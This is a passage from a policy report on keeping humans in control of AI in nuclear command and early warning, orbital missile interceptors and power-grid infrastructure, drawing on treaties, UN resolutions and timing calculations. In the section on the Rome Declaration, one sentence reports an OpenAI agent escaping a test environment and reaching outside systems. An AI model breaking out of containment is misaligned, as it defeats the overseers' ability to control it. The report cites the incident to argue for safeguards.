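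Neighbouring nuclear states have even less time to respond. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No group of people can deliberate in that time, and keeping AI out of Pakistan's command system would not have given them longer. Su and colleagues think the episode gave Pakistan a strong incentive to automate more of its response.

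States claim other benefits for AI in nuclear command, including better detection of attacks and more consistent tracking of enemy forces. Such systems could prevent false alarms as well as cause them. A model that compared satellite data with radar and weather records might have recognised the reflection that caused Oko's false alarm. The case for excluding AI from warning therefore rests more on the difficulty of predicting how it will behave in new situations than on its average accuracy, which may well be better than that of older software.

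### What the nuclear powers have promised

In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is the widest of the commitments because "informing" a decision would include warning and advice. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI, so it doesn't forbid AI in those roles or explain how people would control it.

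The same language was in the first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. The language returned in the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The three countries and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

Most of the later statements appear in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The statements differ in what they put under human control.

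| Date | Who | What humans will control | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| November 2024 | China, US | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| February 2026 | India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No |
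| May 2026 | US | "Informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| 2026 | Russia | Human judgement will have a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| November 2026 | China, US | The launch of any "major military operation" | No |

The American and Russian statements of 2026 come from national reports for that year's NPT review conference. France's report referred to the 2022 promise. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse such control. The association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

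In its report, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of that phrase, written for weapons in general, requires a person to select the target and authorise the attack. This human-approval rule works for a missile but is hard to apply to a briefing. An officer who signs off an assessment written by a model is arguably in the loop, even if they haven't checked any of it.

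Russia has resisted more precise language. In its comments on an earlier UN resolution, it accepted human control over weapons that use AI as an important limit, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Governments could write a definition to meet that objection, but the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing one.

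After the September 2026 summit between the United States and China in Washington, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi reached the understanding in Shenzhen that Bessent described on television. According to AsiaOne, he said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and counted this among the trip's main achievements.

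This is wider and weaker than what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. It would cover a conventional invasion as well as a nuclear strike, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and "autonomous" suggests that AI may do anything short of acting alone. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Officials in Beijing and Washington therefore have no shared wording to turn into orders for their armed forces. The 2024 sentence was vague, but both governments published it. Trump and Xi could put the new understanding in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

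### The General Assembly's demand

Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to turn these separate promises into a common rule. According to United Nations records, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed a draft resolution in October 2025, and the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also says states should tell international forums how they are carrying out these policies, unless doing so would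 harm their security. The preamble lists many of the dangers described above, including false outputs, biased training data and shorter response times.

The resolution applies human control to the whole of NC3, which is more than Biden and Xi did. But it refers throughout to systems "that integrate" AI and never calls on states to keep AI out of them. A government could comply while letting a model run its entire early-warning network, as long as people supervised it and the model could not start a launch decision by itself.

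Even so, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the only other states that voted against it.

RSIS summarises their reasons. Russia thought it too early for the General Assembly to take up the subject, because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the resolution left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China abstained on similar grounds. Pakistan said that it did not address dangers outside NC3 or the differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose.

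The three Western governments were rejecting a demand close to their own 2022 promise. The complaint about benefits explains part of this, since the preamble mentions AI's advantages only for disarmament and for verifying it. Another reason, RSIS suggests, is that even a non-binding resolution creates expectations about how nuclear powers should behave. A government can reinterpret its own promise as its technology changes, but it has less freedom to do so if 118 other countries have adopted the wording and expect it to report on its compliance.

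The United States was also turning against UN work on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the country opposed a broader resolution at the same committee session, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. American diplomats said the broader resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI.

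Resolution 80/23 is not binding, but its last paragraph put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026, despite the nuclear powers' opposition. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could make nuclear weapons more dangerous, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference.

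### The call for a treaty

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear experts and staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, met near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. Their Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control, and launch systems". *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the treaty would aim to maintain "meaningful human control".

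This treaty would come closer to an exclusion than anything governments have adopted, because it would prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command rather than only require supervision. Its scope would depend on the definition of "reckless". If the word covered any model in the launch system, the treaty would impose an absence rule at the execution stage. If it covered only inadequately tested models, every nuclear power could claim to comply already. The treaty's stated aim would also conflict with Russia's objection to "meaningful human control".

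The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) treats the treaty as a serious option but predicts that negotiating it would take years. In the meantime, it recommends smaller steps, such as exchanging national principles on human control, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreeing how to communicate after an incident involving AI. Kimball would start with a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could then hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop AI actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices.

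A firebreak would fit an advice-only rule well. The European Leadership Network refers to an OpenAI agent that had recently escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. The incident shows the weakness of relying on assurances about how a model will behave, though it does not show that a model could break into nuclear command. A model's behaviour matters less if the model is not connected to the launch system.

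### Would any leader hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi gave up nothing in 2024 because leaders and armed forces have little reason to automate a nuclear launch. Elected leaders who proposed it would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to delegate, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Armed forces use AI to find and strike thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, but they have little need for it in a nuclear strike because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

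The argument is strong for a leader who is alive, informed and has time to think, but weaker for one who expects to have none of these advantages. Soviet leaders built Perimeter, a partly automated system, so that retaliation would still happen if a surprise attack killed them before they could order it. They kept a human crew in the system, which supports AI Frontiers' view. But a government with 30 seconds of warning, and weapons that might not survive an attack, would be under more pressure to automate than the Soviet Union was.

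A promise can also be useful if it is made before anyone wants to break it, as the case for banning missiles on the seabed showed. Su and colleagues expect that governments may change their position as they seek to respond at machine speed. A leader who then wanted to automate a launch would have to abandon a public commitment, which generals and legislators could cite against the plan. Congress has already made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

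Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilising. In a crisis, a government that believed its rival's missiles were under a machine's control might be more tempted to strike first. A mutual promise to keep AI out of these decisions could reduce that fear, but only as far as each side believed the other, and outsiders have few ways to check. States would give up little by making such a promise, and it is probably worth having, but it would not do much about the uses of AI that armed forces actually want.

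### The gap in warning and advice

Those uses are mostly in intelligence, warning and analysis, where AI could influence a leader who keeps full control of the launch decision. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise 300 reports about a rival's missile units. The summary wrongly describes a routine exercise as a dispersal for war. A second analyst includes the summary in an assessment, a commander uses the assessment to prepare options, and the president hears that the enemy is getting ready to attack. People approve every step and the president makes the decision, so nobody breaks the 2024 affirmation or the Shenzhen understanding.

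Shanahan considers this kind of indirect influence more likely than an automated launch and harder to see, because the model may run on a system that has no formal link to nuclear command. The 2022 promise to control everything critical to "informing" a decision covers the problem in principle. But France, the United Kingdom and the United States have not explained which actions are critical, or what a person must do to control them.

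A rule barring AI from warning and intelligence would close the gap on paper. States would almost certainly reject it, since four of the five main nuclear powers objected even to a resolution that failed to praise AI's benefits. The rule would also be hard to confine to nuclear matters, because the same satellites and analysts watch for conventional attacks. A ban on AI in everything that might inform a nuclear decision would cover most of a country's military intelligence.

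A narrower rule could require officials to show where AI was used. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The European Leadership Network goes further, saying leaders should know which assessments came from AI, be able to question the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. In the example above, the president's advisers would have known from a label to have someone read the original reports. Labels are less useful when almost every document has one, as may soon be the case.

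States could also keep AI out of part of the warning system. According to Su and colleagues, the United States relies on several independent sensors to confirm an attack before it would launch its land-based missiles. Governments could agree that at least one of these sensors will never use a trained model, and that no alarm counts as confirmed unless that sensor also detects the attack. They would keep most of the benefits of AI, and a model's mistake alone could not produce a confirmed warning. However, the sensor without AI might miss an attack that AI would have detected, and military planners fear missed attacks as well as false alarms.

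None of these measures would help much if a leader had only three minutes to act. Kimball and the European Leadership Network therefore both want states to move away from postures that depend on launching quickly. Missiles that take hours to prepare give people time to find mistakes made by a model or a satellite. A government that accepted the delay would have to trust that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. AI is making that harder to believe because it may help rivals find submarines and mobile launchers. An exclusion limited to nuclear command would still allow this use of AI.

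## Keeping AI out of weapons in orbit

A leader who is warned of a nuclear attack may have several minutes to respond, but an interceptor in orbit might have to fire at a missile within about a minute of its launch, which could leave no time for a person to approve the shot. Most other attacks in space would unfold more slowly, so a rule requiring human approval would seriously limit orbital interceptors but have little effect on other orbital weapons.

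### What is in orbit and what is planned

In September 2026 the US Space Force confirmed for the first time that it had put weapons into orbit, according to CNA's *China urges US to 'stop preparing for war in outer space'* (2026). Geo News' *China warns against space 'battlefield' after US says weapons deployed* (2026) reports that China urged the United States to halt its military build-up in space and Russia called for space to be free of any weapons. China is building such weapons too, and CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* (2026) cites a US military official who confirmed a Chinese test. The usual reading of the Outer Space Treaty allows these weapons as long as they are conventional.

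Some satellites could disable others without carrying anything that looks like a weapon. In 2022 China's Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit. In principle it could do the same to another country's working satellite. The United States has satellites that approach foreign ones to inspect them. In 2020 it accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite that Russia described as an inspector.

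Governments publish little about how much military satellites do on their own, but older experiments show what is possible. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft approached a satellite with no control from the ground, miscalculated its position and bumped into the satellite. In 2007 a pair of American research satellites called Orbital Express met and docked autonomously.

Officials have been more open about Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its space-based interceptors would circle in low orbit and ram missiles in flight. Twelve companies are developing prototypes and have passed a first round of ground tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Flight tests begin in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that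 the Pentagon wants Golden Dome to have its first working capability by summer 2028 and to be complete in 2035. But the interceptors may never be part of it. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now treats them as optional unless industry can make them affordable.

People working on Golden Dome have described different roles for AI. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI would help "to rapidly present options to decision-makers", which an advice-only rule would allow. Defense One (2025) reported that an AI director at Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the twelve companies, wanted to move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person on the loop supervises and may intervene, but the system does not wait for approval.

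Guetlein's plan could include both. He said in August 2026 that AI would combine data from many sensors and help choose the best weapon for each threat. Operators would be able to set the level of automation anywhere "from none to fully automated", and he expected them to choose more automation as a battle sped up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026).

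### How many seconds are left

A missile is easiest to see during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when its engine produces a bright plume. At that point it usually has not released its warheads or any decoys. To hit the missile during this phase, an interceptor has to reach it before it has enough speed to carry its warheads to the target.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives the timing for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the Hwasong-18, whose solid fuel burns faster.

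| Event | Hwasong-15: seconds after launch | Hwasong-18: seconds after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the missile | 45 | 30 |
| Computers have worked out where to aim | 65 | 45 |
| Last useful moment to hit it | 285 | 165 |
| Engine burns out | 289 | 170 |

The time available for a person to decide is what remains after the interceptor's flight:

decision time = last useful moment − moment the aim is ready − interceptor flight time

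The study assumes an interceptor that takes about 40 seconds to accelerate to 4 kilometres a second and would need roughly 120 seconds to cover 400 kilometres. If the nearest interceptor were that far away, the operator would have 285 − 65 − 120 = 100 seconds to decide about a Hwasong-15 and 165 − 45 − 120 = 0 seconds for a solid-fuel Hwasong-18. An interceptor 280 kilometres away would need about 90 seconds, leaving 30 seconds to decide about the Hwasong-18.

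These figures are for targets in the southern and central United States. Defending northern cities would cut the time for either missile by 10 seconds, and defending Alaska would cut it by 20 seconds or more.

A government can therefore give itself more time to decide by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always close. Because interceptors circle the Earth, most of them are far from North Korea at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated how many it would take to keep enough within reach.

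| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing half a minute for human judgement requires relatively few extra interceptors against slow missiles but more than doubles the number needed against fast ones. These estimates assume that every interceptor works and that the enemy uses no countermeasures.

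Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated the cost of the delay. They modelled a defence against 110 missiles in one of China's silo fields, again with interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second. The system would need about 23,000 interceptors if it could fire 15 seconds after a launch, and about 33,000 if it took 45 seconds. The slower version would cost $43 billion more to build and $8.6 billion more each year to maintain, even at a price per interceptor that they consider unrealistically low.

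AI could also give people more time to decide. The American Physical Society suggests that better sensors and machine learning might speed up the calculation of a missile's path, though nobody has measured by how much. If this saved 30 seconds, an operator could use that time to check whether the object was a missile. But the Pentagon could instead use the 30 seconds to buy 10,000 fewer interceptors, and it would have a financial reason to do so. Lair and colleagues warn that a system able to fire after 15 seconds would leave almost no time to decide and might attack a peaceful space launch.

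It is uncertain how much a person could add in 30 seconds. Software could check a list of announced space launches faster than an officer. A person would be more useful in situations the programmers had not foreseen, but those situations also take the longest to understand.

### What each rule would do

An absence rule would keep trained models out of the sensors, the tracking and the interceptors, but it would not ensure that people stay in charge, because ordinary software can fire a weapon automatically. Brilliant Pebbles, an American design from the 1980s, long before modern AI, would have put sensors on each satellite so that it could find missiles without help from other satellites.

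An advice-only rule would let AI track the missile and recommend an interceptor, but a person would have to send the order to fire through a channel the model could not use. Nobody could steer the interceptor after that, because the American Physical Society's design requires it to respond to changes in the missile's path within a tenth of a second. So the rule would have to exempt the homing software or require it to work without a trained model.

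Under a human-approval rule, an officer would approve the attack and AI would assign and fire the interceptors. Golden Dome's automation setting would make this rule very easy to break, because the system would comply at one setting and violate the rule at another, and an operator could presumably change the setting in seconds.

A treaty would also need to specify whether a person can approve an attack before a missile is launched. In a crisis, a commander might authorise the system to attack every missile that leaves North Korea during the next hour. The interceptors would then fire without delay, and the government could say that a person had approved it, but that person would have approved a policy without seeing the launch. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes this as an existing problem in military space operations, where software already makes decisions in milliseconds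 by applying rules that people wrote months earlier. Negotiators could allow advance approval only for a stated area and a few hours at a time, but even then no person would check each shot.

Other targets allow more time for human approval. The Space Force also wants the interceptors to attack missiles after their engines stop, and a missile fired from North Korea would then coast for 20 to 30 minutes. The interceptors could also hit satellites, perhaps even those in the highest common orbits. A satellite follows a predictable path for months, so an attacker rarely has to decide in seconds. States could require human approval for every attack on a satellite and give up very little. They could negotiate separately over the boost phase, which leaves little time for approval.

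### Useful autonomy and dangerous autonomy

A rule against all AI in satellites would be unworkable. Satellites correct their own orbits, point their antennas and shut down faulty equipment when no ground station is in range. SpaceX has more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, and they steer away from predicted collisions automatically. If a person had to approve each manoeuvre, the delay could cause collisions.

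The software that guides a repair satellite to a customer's satellite could also guide a weapon to a target. The difference between servicing and attack is whether the other satellite's owner has agreed. DART and Orbital Express both used autonomy to approach other satellites, and DART accidentally hit the one it was approaching.

Negotiators could base the rule on movement. For example, software could move a satellite away from another country's satellite at any time, but a person would have to authorise any approach closer than 50 kilometres. At a closing speed of one metre a second, covering that distance takes about 14 hours, so waiting for approval would do little harm. The rule would apply to any automatic approach, so negotiators would not have to define AI.

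The rule would need exceptions, since a satellite avoiding one object may pass close to another. It would also not cover weapons that work from a distance, such as lasers and radio jammers. The treaty would have to require approval before a satellite used such a weapon, and other states would find its use much harder to observe than a change of orbit.

### How states could check

Foreign inspectors could examine a satellite before launch, as the experts who discussed nuclear weapons in orbit proposed. They would probably recognise an interceptor. Lair and colleagues estimate that a satellite with a 4-kilometre-a-second interceptor would weigh 715 kilograms, including a 415-kilogram rocket booster that a weather satellite would not need.

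Inspectors could not rely on what they found in a satellite's computer. Operators send new software to satellites by radio to correct faults and add functions, so a government could pass the inspection and install a forbidden model the next day. It could also run the model on the ground. The number of satellites launched would also make inspection difficult, since a constellation of 27,000 interceptors that each lasted five years would need about 15 replacements a day.

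Inspecting hardware would work better. Engineers could build the interceptor so that its motor cannot ignite without a coded signal from the ground, and put that lock in a circuit separate from the satellite's main computer. Inspectors could check the circuit before launch, and no software update could rewire it. This would stop a model on the satellite from firing the interceptor on its own. The owner could still let a computer on the ground send the code, so inspectors would also need some way to check the control centre.

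States can also watch satellites after launch. Radars and telescopes could show whether one had approached another, which would help enforce the 50-kilometre rule, but not whether a person had ordered the move. Observing interceptors would reveal less, because they would orbit normally until they fired. During a test, other countries could measure the time between the target missile's launch and the interceptor's. A gap of only 45 seconds for a solid-fuel missile would probably mean there was no pause for a decision, but the crew could have given approval before a scheduled test.

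The size of a constellation can also indicate whether its interceptors fire automatically. If it has too few interceptors to reach its intended targets after a 30-second pause for human approval, its owner cannot be relying on a person to approve each shot. A larger constellation doesn't prove that a person does, because the owner might use the extra interceptors against a larger attack and still fire automatically.

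An inspector satellite could fly close enough to photograph a suspect one. Pictures might reveal a booster or a robotic arm, but neither pictures nor radiation detectors of the kind proposed for finding nuclear warheads could distinguish a forbidden AI model from a permitted one. A close approach can also look like the start of an attack, so states would have to agree on notice, speeds and minimum distances. Even then, the inspector would need some autonomy to avoid a collision.

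### The draft treaty and the talks in Geneva

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences, including interceptors, whether or not they used AI. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Russia and China proposed a wider ban in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Their draft treaty would prohibit placing any weapon in space, and using or threatening force against another party's satellites. It defines a weapon in space as an object made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space or on Earth. The treaty would clearly ban Golden Dome's interceptors. A satellite built for repairs would be harder to classify, since its owner could use it as a weapon without converting it.

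The United States objected that the draft had no verification system and left verification to a later agreement. It also complained that countries could still develop ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, like the one China used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007, and could store orbital weapons ready for launch. American officials raised some of these points again at the Security Council in 2024. But the United States now has weapons in orbit and may want thousands more, so better verification alone would probably not persuade it to sign.

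A rule on AI would be easier for the United States to accept because it could keep its interceptors. The rule would do less for China, whose missiles would still be exposed to a constellation built against North Korea. Requiring human approval for boost-phase intercepts could even make China's position worse, because the United States would need more interceptors to make up for the delay and could use the larger constellation against Chinese missiles or satellites. Limiting the number of interceptors would address that concern, but it would also increase the pressure to fire them automatically.

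The main forum for these questions is a UN working group on preventing an arms race in space. The General Assembly created it in 2024 by merging two rival groups, one backed by Russia and the other by Western countries, and gave it until 2028 to finish. Its second year of talks in Geneva ended with very little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, said the opposing sides seemed to be living in two different worlds. A rule on approaching other countries' satellites would require less of them than the draft treaty, because no country would have to give up a weapon. However, the group works by consensus, so a single government could still block such a rule.

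## Keeping AI from running critical infrastructure on its own

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and transport whose failure would endanger a population. An agreement on AI in these systems would apply to thousands of companies and local authorities, while one on AI in nuclear command or in orbit would apply to a few armed forces. The infrastructure agreement would also limit what a country does at home with its own equipment.

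Governments could agree to two different kinds of rule, which people often confuse. An autonomy limit would bar governments from letting AI run their own power, water or transport systems unsupervised. An attack ban would bar them from using AI to damage those systems in another country. A government could obey one and break the other, for example by keeping people in control of its own grid while its intelligence service used an AI agent to shut down a neighbour's.

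### Why other countries have an interest

A country has an obvious reason to want its neighbours to accept a ban on attacks, but less reason to care how they run their own systems, unless a failure can spread across the border.

Failures on electricity grids can spread across borders. On 4 November 2006 a German grid company switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines then had to carry more power. To relieve one of them, staff changed the connections at a substation without first calculating the effect, and increased the load instead. The line shut down, others followed within seconds, and the European grid split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power, some as far away as Spain.

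People caused that blackout, so human approval does not make an action safe. But a model that switched lines on its own could start the same kind of cascade, putting Spanish households at as much risk as German ones. The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies in seven countries. The guidance warns that AI decisions can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly, which leaves less time between events. If many grid companies bought the same model, it might also make the same mistake for all of them at once.

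Rivals that share no grid have a weaker interest in limiting AI autonomy over power systems. If its power failed during a crisis, a government might blame an enemy for a software fault, so the United States and China would both gain something from knowing that the other's grid was run reliably. But an autonomy limit would matter most to neighbours with connected grids, who could negotiate it among themselves.

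### What AI does in these systems now

Engineers have used machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years, mostly to make predictions. According to CISA, some modern controllers, the small computers that regulate a single machine or process, run trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Models at a higher level check for early signs of faults and alert operators. Others predict when a generator will need maintenance or recommend how to run a site. Companies use large language models mainly on their business networks, where the models may process data exported from the plant.

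The *Critical Infrastructure* guidance from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives further examples: AI can adjust traffic lights, predict sewage overflows that would affect drinking water, and forecast power grid imbalances every 15 minutes.

Most of these models advise people, but the ones in controllers and traffic lights can act directly. Owners may not know which of their machines contain AI. CISA advises owners to require suppliers, by contract, to disclose it, and warns that some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work.

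### Why an absence rule would fail

When a tree falls against a high-voltage line, the short circuit draws a very large current, which can damage equipment and destabilise nearby generators. A protective relay, which measures current and voltage, detects the fault and makes a circuit breaker cut off the line. This typically takes about a tenth of a second, roughly half the time a person needs to press a button after seeing a light.

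People are also too slow when a large power station fails. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, starts to fall because the remaining generators slow down under the extra load. Before any reserves respond, the initial rate is:

fall in hertz per second = 50 × share of power lost ÷ (2 × inertia)

Inertia here is the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply the grid at full output. If 10 per cent of the power is lost and the inertia is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.5 hertz per second. After two seconds it reaches 49 hertz, and relays in continental Europe start disconnecting blocks of customers to bring demand back in line with supply. Without that, the frequency would reach 47.5 hertz after another three seconds, and power stations would begin to disconnect to avoid damage.

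A grid therefore needs machines that act without human approval, and an absence rule has no good way to deal with them. If the rule defined AI broadly, it would ban equipment whose work no person could do. This could happen, because CISA's description of AI techniques includes "ladder logic", the simple if-then programs that have run factories for decades. If the rule covered only trained models, it would allow the relays and any amount of conventional automation, but ban models that warn operators about failing equipment.

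A narrower absence rule could work for the last layer of protection. CISA says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems, and that AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements. Governments could require a conventional relay to protect every major power line, whatever software the operator used elsewhere. A trained model might then control a battery or a pump, but only within limits it could not change. CISA similarly recommends returning control to conventional automation or to people when the AI's output falls outside safe limits.

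### Where a person could give approval

Other tasks leave more time, so the rule could vary with the task.

| Task | Time available | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | Conventional automation only |
| Shed load when frequency falls | A few seconds | A person approves the plan in advance |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Usually minutes | A person approves each action |
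| Restart the grid after a blackout | Hours | A person approves each step |
| Schedule maintenance | Days or weeks | AI only gives advice |

For load shedding, a model could study years of demand and propose which districts to disconnect first, while leaving out hospitals. Engineers would check the plan, change it if necessary and program the approved settings into ordinary relays. In an emergency, the relays would follow those settings without input from the model. This is much safer than a commander's advance approval of missile interceptors in orbit, because the engineers know exactly which districts may lose power, while the commander cannot know what the interceptors will detect.

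Restarting a grid is slower and needs more judgement. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with a few that don't, such as hydroelectric plants. They use these to energise a line, start another station and reconnect some customers, then repeat the process. If they reconnect too many customers at once, the restored section can collapse again. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, this work continued into the next morning. A model could recommend each step and carry it out once an operator agreed. Waiting a minute for approval would make little difference to a process that takes hours.

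Human approval is only useful if the operator can judge the AI's recommendation. In August 2003 the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working without the operators realising, and later that afternoon about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. An agreement could therefore require regular drills in which operators restart part of the system with the model switched off, perhaps on a simulator.

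A rule that limits AI to giving advice is easier to build into the equipment. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network, through a one-way link where possible, without giving the AI system lasting access to that network.

### The European rules and the 2025 guidance

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding international rule on AI in infrastructure. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI in "safety components" for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that the failure of these components could endanger many people's lives and health. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them, but the Act does not require a person to approve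 each action.

The category is narrower than its name suggests. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls it a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once to qualify. The Commission draws fine distinctions in its examples.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
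| Measures pressure in the water supply | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | Its link to any harm is indirect |

The two grid-monitoring systems are hard to tell apart, since both detect anomalies and leave the decision to a person. The Commission also accepts that a bad forecast of grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability, but does not consider the link to harm direct enough. The Act classifies systems by their role in safety, so the category can include systems that only give advice and leave out autonomous ones.

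These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that enter service before then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives private companies a reason to install AI before the deadline, much as navies installed listening devices on the seabed before anyone negotiated over it.

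CISA's guidance is closer to a human-approval rule. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment "without a human in the loop", because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It also advises them to keep an inventory of their AI components and log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's. But the guidance is voluntary, and the seven countries that produced it are close partners that do not include China, India or Russia.

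### The norm against attacking infrastructure

Governments have already accepted a version of the attack ban. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly agreed by consensus to be guided by the group's report (United Nations, 2021). One norm, which the UN restated in 2021, is that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" in breach of their obligations under international law. It is mainly useful in peacetime, because the laws of war separately determine when armed forces may attack a power station. The norm doesn't depend on the method of attack, so it covers attacks by AI agents as much as those by human hackers.

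States have repeatedly affirmed their support for the norms. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, two rival UN groups both acknowledged them between 2018 and 2021 and tried to make them more practical. A permanent forum has since taken over this work, and Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* lists its first substantive session for July 2026.

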